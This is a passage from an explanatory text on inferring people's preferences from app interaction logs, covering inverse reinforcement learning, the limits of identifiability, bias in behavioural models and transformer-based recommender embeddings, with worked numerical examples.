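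For the woman on the train, this gives two inequalities. Continuing at the first advert is optimal if r₂ + γr₃ ≥ 0, and continuing at the second is optimal if r₃ ≥ 0. The reward r₁ appears in neither, because she is already looking at the first advert when she makes her choice. If the second advert has a reward of −1, the concert must have a reward of at least 1/γ, which is about 1.1 if γ is 0.9 and 2 if γ is 0.5. If the analyst assumes she is less patient, the minimum reward for the concert must be higher to explain the same behaviour.

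Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added rules for choosing one. They choose the reward that makes the observed action better than the next-best action by the widest margin, within a limit on the size of any reward. They also penalize the total size of the rewards, which favours solutions in which only a few states have nonzero rewards. A linear program can find the answer efficiently.

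With a limit of 1 and γ = 0.9, the sum of the woman's two gaps is r₂ + 1.9r₃. Without a penalty, the best solution sets both rewards to 1, as if she enjoyed the second advert as much as the concert. With a penalty of between 1 and 1.9 per unit of reward, the second advert gets 0 and the concert keeps its 1. This answer is more sensible, but it comes from the penalty, not from her actions. It also treats the advert as neutral, although she may hate it.

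Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out two further weaknesses of the linear program. It needs a good estimate of what the person would do in every state, which is hard to get for states the person rarely visits. And in some problems there is no gap to maximise, because every action has an equally good alternative. The first weakness is serious for interaction logs, since most users have never seen most screens.

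Ng and Russell also gave a version for the more realistic case in which the analyst has only recorded sessions. It describes each state by features, such as the topic of a clip, and estimates a weight for each one. As The Gradient explains, the algorithm starts with a randomly generated policy and chooses the weights that put the recorded behaviour's score as far above that policy's as possible. It then computes the best policy under those weights, adds it to the comparison policies and chooses the weights again. It repeats these steps many times.

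### How this differs from a revealed preference test

Krishnamurthy treats both methods as ways of recovering a utility function from decisions, and argues that revealed preference generalises classical inverse reinforcement learning in three respects. One is that revealed preference tests whether any utility function fits the decisions before estimating one, while the classical method assumes that one does. A log can fail Afriat's test because the theorem assumes that more is better, but every log satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities because a reward of zero makes every action optimal.

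Krishnamurthy also describes revealed preference as active and inverse reinforcement learning as passive. In his main application, a drone changes its movements to see how an enemy radar responds. An app that moves its adverts from concert clips to football clips does something similar, but economists who study old household records are as passive as an analyst reading a log. Finally, he says that revealed preference handles continuous quantities, such as minutes of football watched, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning uses a finite list of actions.

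In return, inverse reinforcement learning can represent the consequences of actions. In the revealed preference test, what the woman watches in week 1 has no effect on what she can watch in week 2. In a Markov decision process, an action can change which options come next, so the analyst can explain why someone would sit through an advert.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Real users do not always act optimally. If the woman closes the app at the second advert once in twenty sessions, no reward makes both closing it and keeping it open strictly best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) dealt with this by giving every possible session a probability.

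The analyst first chooses the features and adds up their values over each session. One session might contain three football clips, one lesson and two adverts. These totals are the session's feature counts, f. The session's reward is θ·f, the sum of each count times its weight. The analyst wants to find the weights θ.

The next step is to average the feature counts over all the logged sessions and look for a probability distribution over possible sessions with the same averages. Usually there are many. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so that it contains no preference that the averages don't require. When every action has a certain result, this distribution has the form

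P(session) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible sessions. Two sessions with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a session about 2.7 times as likely. This is the logit formula again, with whole sessions in place of single clicks.

To find the weights, the analyst maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the logged sessions. The slope of its logarithm is simple:

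gradient = average feature counts in the log − average feature counts the model expects

The analyst raises the weight for football if users watched more of it than the model predicts, and lowers it if they watched less. When each action has only one possible result, this search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, and at the global maximum the average amount of football users watched equals the average the model predicts.

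Calculating the model's expected counts takes the most computation, because the number of possible sessions grows exponentially with their length. The algorithm therefore works through states instead of sessions. A backward pass starts from the end and sums, for each state, the exponentiated rewards of every possible continuation. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then starts from the first screen and uses these probabilities to calculate how often a user would visit each state.

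#### A worked example

Suppose that 20 per cent of the sessions in a log have no clips, 30 per cent have one and 50 per cent have two. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 clips. The only feature is the number of clips, so the probability of a session is proportional to exp(θ × clips).

With θ = 0, all three kinds of session are equally likely and the predicted average is 1 clip. The gradient is 1.3 − 1 = 0.3, so θ should rise. With θ = 1, the predicted average is about 1.58 clips, which is too high. The predicted and observed averages match at θ ≈ 0.47.

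| Clips in the session | Share in the log | Share predicted with θ ≈ 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 49.5% |

The 0.47 means that each further clip makes a session exp(0.47), or about 1.6, times as likely. Its size also depends on how random the user's behaviour is, as in the logit model, so it isn't an amount of pleasure. It also doesn't show that the user is glad to have watched the clips.

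The fit to the three shares is partly luck, because the method uses only the average. If 35 per cent of sessions had no clip and 65 per cent had two, the average would still be 1.3. The analyst would get the same weight and predict that 31 per cent of sessions have one clip, although none do. An analyst who noticed the problem could fix it by adding a feature for sessions with exactly one clip.

Even the sign of the weight depends on how the analyst counts the possible sessions. The calculation above allows one session of each kind. Suppose instead that the user can pick either of two clips each time she watches something, and that the analyst counts each pick separately. There is then one possible session with no clip, two with one clip and four with two. A user who was indifferent between all seven would average 1.43 clips, more than 1.3. The fitted weight is now about −0.23, so the user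 seems to dislike clips slightly, whereas she seemed to like them under the first count, even though the log and the predicted shares haven't changed.

#### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they recorded for 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the turns between them. They described each route with 22 features, including the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding poor recordings, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

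On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 72.4 per cent for a model that always took the fastest route. It matched at least 90 per cent of the real route in 53 per cent of trips, against 43 per cent for the fastest-route model. Driving suits the method unusually well, because the map shows every option, turns lead where drivers expect, and the researchers knew the destination. In a browsing session, a developer rarely knows what the user is trying to reach.

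Ziebart and colleagues also compared their maximum-entropy model with one that applies a logit-style formula at every junction. Suppose three routes are equally good, and the first fork leads either to route 3 or to a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The junction model gives route 3 half the traffic and the others a quarter each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The researchers object that the best route may not be the most likely one in the junction model, and their own model predicted the taxi trips slightly better. It is less clear which model suits feeds. If routes 1 and 2 are nearly identical football clips and route 3 is a Spanish lesson, giving the lesson half and each clip a quarter is more plausible, as it was for near-duplicates in the click data.

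Feeds are also more random than roads. When actions have uncertain results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has only a limited effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for a driver turning left, but a user may swipe because they don't know what comes next.

### Applying the method to user records

*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, de Rijke and colleagues, 2017) proposed using inverse reinforcement learning for search engines and recommenders, and first tried it on visitors to an archaeological museum. The museum had information points on eight topics, each showing three objects, and recorded which objects visitors looked at and for how long. Removing incomplete records left 4,694 sessions, 1,135 of them by children. The researchers described each state by topic, the object's place in the order and the time spent, and fitted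 maximum-entropy reward weights separately for children and adults.

Food had the highest weight in both groups. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, and death had 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children. The researchers found the difference for death intuitive, since children are curious about scary things.

But the raw weights are not comparable between the groups. Each situation has exactly one topic and one place in the order, so an analyst can add 1 to all eight topic weights and subtract 1 from all three order weights without changing any situation's reward. It is fairer to compare each topic with the average topic in the same group. The weight for death relative to that average is −0.39 for adults and −0.23 for children, so most of the difference between the groups disappears. The model also treats the time a visitor spends as part of the situation, although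 the visitor chooses it. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and report no test of the weights on new sessions.

Differences between individual users are even harder to measure. Halperin (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing*, modelled how mobile-phone customers spread their data allowance over a month. The reward had five parameters, including sensitivity to price and the value of using no data that day. He simulated customers with identical parameters, so any difference between the estimates had to be noise. With ten months of daily records per customer, the standard deviation of the estimates was nearly as large as their average for all but one parameter. Two customers would be hard to tell apart unless their true parameters differed by a factor of two or more.

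Halperin used this result to question an earlier study of 1,000 real customers. The study had found large differences between customers from nine months of data, but some or all of those differences could be noise. He recommends fitting the model to groups of similar customers, which makes the estimates steadier but removes the differences between individuals that a developer usually wants for personalising a service.

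His model is easy to fit because each day's choice depends only on that day's reward. It assumes the customer doesn't consider how today's use will affect the rest of the month, so it needs a term for the number of days left as a substitute for planning. This undermines part of the reason for using inverse reinforcement learning, which was to explain actions by their later consequences.

### Limited attention on YouTube

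Users also act without finding out everything they could. The economic theory of rational inattention treats this as a choice in which people weigh the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. Suppose half the football thumbnails in a feed lead to goals, worth 1 to a user, and half to arguments, worth −0.5. If she opens them all, she gets 0.25 per thumbnail on average. If she reads each description and opens only the goals, she gets 0.5 minus the effort of reading. If that effort exceeds 0.25, she is better off opening everything, including arguments she dislikes.

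Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, turned this idea into a revealed-preference test. In their model, viewers start with a belief about how popular a video is, choose how much attention to give it, update the belief and then respond. The view count measures popularity, and the response is the number of comments and the balance of likes and dislikes. The test checks whether some utility function and some cost of attention would make both the attention and the response optimal.

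The researchers divided the videos by category and by clusters that a neural network formed from their thumbnails and descriptions. They treated the viewers of each set of videos, about 3,500 people, as a single decision-maker. Most groups of viewers behaved consistently with the model, and the researchers report that it predicted commenting accurately. They conclude that users prefer to comment on videos that seem popular.

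A group can pass this test even if few of its members would pass it individually, so the result says little about any one viewer. Passing is also easier when the analyst can adjust both the utility function and the assumed effort of paying attention. If the model uses raw comment counts, popular videos would get more comments because more people saw them, even if no viewer was more likely to comment. The predictions are therefore better evidence for the model than the consistency test, but accurate predictions don't show that viewers weigh information against effort. The model also treats each decision separately, with one comment having no effect on the next opportunity to comment, so it is more useful for explaining attention than sequences of actions.

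### Likes, learning and habit

Other research assumes a reward and estimates how people learn from it. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) treats likes as the reward for posting. It analyses over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about fashion and gardening. The study tests whether rewards explain the sequence of actions, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, but it is not strictly inverse reinforcement learning because the reward is an input.

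Their model predicts how long a user waits before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, and the loss is greater when recent posts have earned many. The model therefore predicts that users post sooner after a period with more likes. For each person, the researchers estimated how fast they learn, how long they wait at the start and how much effort bothers them. On Instagram, the model described about 70 per cent of users better than a model in which likes had no effect. The researchers then controlled the likes in an online experiment with 176 participants, which confirmed that likes influenced how soon people posted.

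The alternative model in that comparison was weak because it assumed that each person posts at a steady average rate. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera et al., 2026) compared seven models on 2,696 Twitter users. One model represented habit by predicting that users would keep to the average pace of their recent posts, regardless of likes. A mixture of reward learning and habit described the data best, both in the first sample and in a second sample with a preregistered analysis. The finding that likes matter therefore stands, but reward learning alone does not explain when people post.

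Habit is a problem for inferring rewards from logs. If someone posts out of habit, an algorithm that attributes every action to its reward will assign a high reward to posting. Turner and colleagues found more signs of habit in people who posted more often, and those people contribute the most data to a log.

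## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Even an endless log with no recording errors can mislead an analyst about someone's reward function. Several reward functions may predict exactly the same actions, an identifiability problem that more logging can't solve. The analyst may also misspecify the behavioural model, the assumption about how a person's reward produces their actions, for example by mistaking a habit for a pleasure.

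### Different rewards, same behaviour

Scaling the rewards is the simplest change that leaves behaviour the same. As in the logit model, an analyst can infer the size of a user's rewards only relative to how randomly she acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a person who acts more randomly than the analyst assumed as having smaller rewards. The scale matters when a developer has to weigh the user's reward against someone else's, for instance when two people share a television, but not when the developer only wants to find her favourite option.

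Potential shaping is less obvious. The analyst gives each screen s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next screen s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole session, the potential that the formula adds at each step cancels the one it subtracts at the next. Only the potential of the first screen remains, and the user can't change it, so all her possible plans gain or lose the same amount.

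For the woman who sits through two adverts to reach a concert clip, one possible reward function gives each advert −1 and the concert 2, with γ = 0.9. Giving the concert screen a potential of 2, and every other screen 0, produces a second reward function.

| Screen and action | She enjoys the concert | She enjoys pressing "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| First advert, continue or close | −1 | −1 |
| Second advert, continue | −1 | 0.8 |
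| Second advert, close | −1 | −1 |
| Concert clip | 2 | 0 |
| Discounted total if she always continues | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The two columns give the same total for every plan she could follow in this app, including closing it early. A developer who only wants to know which of these plans suits her best can use either column.

Now suppose the developer adds a menu, with no reward of its own, where she can open the concert directly or after one advert. According to the concert column, opening it directly is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the advert lowers this to 0.72. According to the "continue" column, the direct route is worth nothing and the route with the advert is still worth 0.72. A developer who used the "continue" column would keep the advert, believing that it benefits her. The columns also give different predictions for less patient users. With γ = 0.4, the concert column predicts that a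 user would close the app at the first advert, while the "continue" column predicts that she would carry on.

Two reward functions can also predict the same behaviour if they differ only on outcomes that the user can't choose between and have the same average. If each swipe brings a football clip or a Spanish lesson with equal probability, a reward of 2 for football and 0 for Spanish averages 1 per swipe, as does the reverse, so both predict the same swiping. If the recommender starts to show football nine times out of ten, the average becomes 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second.

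Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these changes are the only harmless ones. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between chance outcomes in a way that keeps the average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then worked out how much each standard behavioural model leaves open:

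- The optimality model assumes that the person always takes a best action. It usually reveals which policies are best but not how the others rank.
- Boltzmann rationality applies the logit formula to long-run totals, so better actions are more likely. With a known level of randomness, it leaves open only potential shaping and the movement between chance outcomes.
- Maximum causal entropy, a version of the maximum-entropy method for actions with uncertain results, leaves the same two changes open.

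If a person follows one of the last two models and the app stays the same, the remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless. A change to the app removes this guarantee, and developers usually infer preferences because they want to change the app. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that acting on one reward instead of the other loses little value. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour are at the maximum distance from each other. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the user's actions have no effect on what comes next. These are worst cases, and a small change to an app will often do no harm.

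*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that these limits also hold for continuous states and actions, and that behaviour provides no information about rewards for events that never occur. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a similar question about an agent's model of the world. Several such models can fit the same behaviour, and they may imply different actions once circumstances change.

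Analysts often get a single answer by adopting a convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A common convention sets the reward of an "anchor" action, such as closing the app, to zero on every screen. For the woman on the train, this produces the misleading answer, in which the concert has a reward of zero and pressing "continue" at the second advert has a reward of 1.8.

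### One percentage, several preferences

Suppose users of a video app continue their session at 73 per cent of steps and leave at 27 per cent. In a logit model, the difference in value between continuing and leaving is the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. The analyst concludes that users prefer to continue.

That conclusion assumes that every step is a choice. On some steps, the user may continue without deciding, because the next clip starts by itself or swiping has become a habit. If a is the share of steps that are automatic in this way, users continue on a fraction (0.73 − a)/(1 − a) of the steps where they do decide.

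| Automatic steps | Deliberate steps on which users continue | Implied value of continuing compared with leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.7 |
| 46% | 50% | 0 |
| 63% | 27% | −1 |

If 46 per cent of steps are automatic, the deliberate steps are split evenly between staying and leaving, and users are indifferent. If 63 per cent are automatic, users prefer leaving as strongly as the first analysis had them preferring to stay. A million more steps would give a more precise estimate of the 73 per cent rate of staying, but would not show which automatic share is correct. The log only rules out a share above 73 per cent.

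The logit model can also err in the opposite direction. If one step in ten ends the session because the user's train has arrived, users continue on 81 per cent of the steps where they have a choice, and the model underestimates how much they like the app.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that some reward makes the maximum-entropy model fit any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. The analyst can always calculate that reward, but it may not be people's actual reward if they don't act as the model assumes. Because the model fits even then, a poor fit can't warn the analyst of the error.

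In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes that people only make random errors can't tell that she underestimated the work. One who assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing all night. Random errors average out over a long log, but a systematic error like hers recurs, so it looks more and more like a preference.

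### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst can't infer the reward and the behavioural model together without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the resulting behaviour and has to split it into the two parts.

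If we assume nothing about the planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, then any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This is because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. More data can't help, because this is true even if the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

One might reply that such a planner is absurd and that a sensible analyst would prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why that doesn't work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three odd explanations. Applied to the woman's three hours of video, they are:

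- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment, and she does it.
- She hates exactly what she is doing at each moment, and always picks the worst action available.

All three explanations are simple and fit her behaviour perfectly. Adding a few lines to the shortest program for any explanation that fits her behaviour is enough to calculate that behaviour, and a few more lines can turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations. The programs for all three are therefore not much longer than the shortest one.

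The same reasoning applies to the sign of the reward. Suppose the correct explanation is that she wants sleep but is weak at resisting videos. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation, in which she wants to avoid sleep but is bad at avoiding it, and her behaviour is identical. The second program needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't choose between them by simplicity.

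Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the odd ones. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the explanation has to include judgements that aren't in the behaviour.

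The argument has a technical weakness because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. "Reasonable" has no settled definition. But designing a language that favours the correct explanation requires already knowing it, so this objection doesn't help an analyst.

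In practice, no analyst considers every possible planner. The logit model, for example, assumes that better actions are more likely, which rules out someone who always picks the worst action. Analysts can't derive such assumptions from the log itself.

### How far a person may depart from the model

Every behavioural model is somewhat wrong, so it would help to know how wrong a model can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that assumes one model but receives unlimited data from a person who follows another. They ask whether the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same best policies as the person's true reward, or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

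| Assumed model | The best policies are still right if | The whole ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The person takes all the best actions and no others | Not guaranteed, even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only the level of randomness is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | There is no simple description | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

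The optimality model is not robust to any departure from its assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is much more robust for identifying the best policies. In the 73 per cent example, an automatic share of 20 per cent makes the logit estimate too high, but the analyst still gets the direction right because continuing is both the better action and the more common one. Above an automatic share of 46 per cent, continuing is the worse action but still the more common one, so the guarantee no longer applies.

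Getting the whole ranking right is much harder. Suppose that football clips start by themselves and users continue 73 per cent of the time, but 46 per cent of steps are automatic. Knife-sharpening clips need a tap, and users choose to watch them 60 per cent of the time. The logit model ranks football above knives. On deliberate steps, however, users are indifferent between football and leaving, but prefer knives to leaving. No single correction for randomness can fix the ranking, because the two kinds of clip have different automatic shares.

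None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how the app works. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper proved that such a mistake can prevent the models from recovering exactly the right best policies, but left open whether a small mistake would cause only a small error. Their 2024 paper found that even a tiny mistake about either can leave the inferred reward about half the maximum distance from the true one. They consider the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers tend to choose its value somewhat arbitrarily.

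The 2024 paper also shows that small differences in behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Analysts always face such differences because they estimate behaviour from a limited number of sessions. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof uses people whose rewards are all close to zero, so that a slight change in behaviour reverses what they seem to prefer. Skalse and Abate's measure adjusts rewards to a common size before comparing them, so a reversed preference counts as a large error even if the person hardly cares.

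These results all concern guarantees, so they don't show how often inference fails in practice. The 2023 paper notes that some failures disappear if the analyst can rule out most reward functions in advance. For instance, if only one event in the app can have any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more encouraging result for people who are slightly mistaken about their goal. If a reward close to the true one explains a person's behaviour in every environment, the inferred reward works about as well in a new environment as the person would. Automatic continuing can violate this condition. When the automatic share is 63 per cent, the reward that explains the behaviour has the opposite sign from the true one, and switching off autoplay would change the explanatory reward again.

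### Observing people in several environments

One way to address the identifiability problem is to watch people in more than one environment. Suppose the developer runs a version of the app in which the second advert leads to a blank screen. If the woman stops pressing "continue", she was probably waiting for the concert rather than enjoying the button.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stated that an analyst can recover a reward up to an added constant from the behaviour of two people who share it but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, provided that the two situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potential shaping. If shaping the reward with one set of potentials in the first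 situation and another set in the second produces the same new reward, the analyst can't distinguish the new reward from the old one by observing behaviour.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether behaviour in two environments determines the reward. The analyst builds a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments and calculates its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. This condition can hold even for two users of the same app who differ only in patience, which the discount factor represents.

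The added constant is harmless if closing the app is one of the states. If the analyst models only the screens inside the app, the constant makes it impossible to tell whether any of them is better than leaving, which is often what the developer most needs to know.

Rolland and colleagues also found that if the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the day of the week, the reward is never fully identifiable, no matter how many people are observed. Users may love Saturdays, but their actions in the app can't reveal this because they don't affect what day it is. For the same reason, this gap is often harmless, and Rolland and colleagues ask when the data are enough to find the best policy in a new environment without identifying the whole reward. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such transfer is possible when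 the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent, which roughly means that none is a combination of the others.

This approach assumes that everyone has the same reward, that the behavioural model is right and that the analyst knows each person's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined what happens when the discount factors are unknown. In a small test environment with only two experts, the researchers found a reward that reproduced the behaviour for every pair of discount factors they tried, but about 40 per cent of those rewards led to large errors on new tasks. With more experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, so observing more people can expose some wrong assumptions.

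Changing the environment can't expose all of Armstrong and Mindermann's odd explanations, because they already cover what a person would do in every environment. An analyst can learn about the 73 per cent by turning off autoplay only if they assume that this makes users decide without changing what they want.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had rewards. Some simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to model how these people turned rewards into movements, then used it to infer the rewards from the movements.

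Behaviour alone cannot determine the reward, so researchers in one study assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they knew the true reward for 7,000 tasks and inferred it for another 1,000. In the other, they knew none of the rewards, but started the network that modelled the person's planning as a nearly perfect planner and then let it adjust.

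They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. The average score across the simulated people was 67 per cent when the network assumed perfect planning and 80 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. Learning the planner raised the average to about 90 per cent with known rewards and 86 per cent without them.

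Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support that conclusion mainly for people who made no random errors. For two of the six types with random errors, the exact planner scored below 9 per cent, and its overall average was only 72.

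Another result matters more for interaction logs because it shows that a model can predict behaviour well and still recover almost nothing about what the person wants. When the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from a nearly perfect planner, the score fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do on new grids with the same rewards. For perfect planners, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the next best version.

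Both further assumptions are hard to meet for a video app. Known rewards would require tasks with an agreed goal, such as finding a particular clip, and people may behave differently when they browse late at night. If the developer assumes that users plan almost perfectly, they assume much of what they wanted to find out. The experiment also involved no real people.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's rewards than rational behaviour does, if the analyst knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole with two rewards beyond it, one larger than the other. A rational person walks away regardless of which reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which it is. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an analyst who knows about the optimism learns more from their behaviour. An analyst who assumes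 the optimist is rational will misread it.

Biases can also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind assume a person's policy stays fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning. This is more realistic for someone in their first weeks with an app, but it replaces the assumption of a fixed policy with an assumption about how people learn.

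### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend using normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions when they interpret one another. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win so that she can charm him, and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These two rewards are opposites, and calling is rational under both. Most observers would still assume that she wants the money.

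More evidence about Alice would help, such as how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she reaches her decisions. If her reasoning uses the odds and ignores Bob's manner, she is playing for money. But establishing which parts of her brain represent the odds also requires interpretation.

The video app's developer might assume that users rarely hate what they deliberately choose, and that overriding a bedtime lock at eleven is a lapse rather than a change of mind. The first assumption lets the developer rule out the possibility that the woman always picks the worst action. The second implies that she wants sleep. Someone who trusts her later choice over her earlier one will reject the second assumption, and nothing in the log can prove them wrong. Disagreement about what is rational has persisted even in experiments. In a study by Slovic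 and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

If developers state their assumptions, others can at least check how much the conclusions depend on them. A developer who reports that users prefer to continue can add that this conclusion holds only if fewer than 46 per cent of steps are automatic. Requiring an active decision after every clip would give some evidence about that share. If users then continued only 40 per cent of the time, many of the earlier steps were probably automatic, though some users might have left because of the interruptions.

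## Learned embeddings of interaction histories

A developer can also skip the reward function and train a neural network to predict the next event in the log. This needs no behavioural model, so the developer doesn't have to assume how well users plan or how many of their steps are automatic. The predictions are also easy to check against what users do next. But the network represents each user as a list of numbers that nobody designed to describe what the user wants.

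### From a history to a prediction

The network's input is a sequence of tokens, usually one per event. For the woman with the video app, one token might combine the video (a quarrel about football), her response (she watched it twice and opened the comments) and the circumstances (after midnight, on her phone). *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a Netflix model that compresses the action, its context and the item's metadata into a single token. The first part of the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers).

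A transformer, the type of network behind AI chatbots, then processes the sequence. Each layer updates every event's vector with a weighted mix of earlier events' vectors, and the weights depend on what those events were. A skipped Spanish lesson can therefore count differently after ten finished lessons than after ten football clips. The output at the most recent event is the user vector h, an embedding of her whole history. Some systems average the outputs at all events instead.

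Each item that the app could show also has a vector, v. Its score is h·v, the sum of the products of matching numbers. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next item is i) = exp(h·vᵢ) / Σ exp(h·vⱼ), where the sum runs over every candidate j

This is the logit formula again, with h·vᵢ in place of the stable part of the utility. Suppose h = (1, 0.5) and there are only two candidates.

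| Candidate | v | Score h·v | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative clip | (2, 0) | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 62% |
| Tutorial | (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 38% |

The training loss for an event is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to what the user did. The loss is 0.47 if she opens the clip and 0.97 if she opens the tutorial. Training lowers the average loss by changing the item vectors and the weights that produce h.

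If only h changes, it moves towards the vector of the item she opened and away from the average of the item vectors, weighted by their predicted shares. If she opens the tutorial, the direction is (1, 1) − (1.62, 0.38) = (−0.62, 0.62). Moving h by half of this gives h = (0.69, 0.81) and raises the tutorial's predicted share to 53 per cent. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adjusts its weights by the same rule, observed minus expected. *Efficient and Effective Query Context-Aware Learning-to-Rank Model for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) explains that a transformer can predict the next item at every position in a history in a single pass, so one long history supplies many training examples.

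Adding up the scores of a whole catalogue for every event would take a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues compare the title that the user chose with a random 1 per cent of the others. This lowers the scores of titles that were never on the user's screen, as happens in a logit model fitted to the wrong choice set. What the recommender showed in the past therefore affects what the network learns.

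### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

In the example, the second number in h may not measure the user's interest in learning, even though the tutorial's second number is 1 and the clip's is 0. Suppose the developer adds the user's second number to her first, and subtracts each item's first number from its second.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
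| Provocative clip | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Tutorial | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Score of the clip | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
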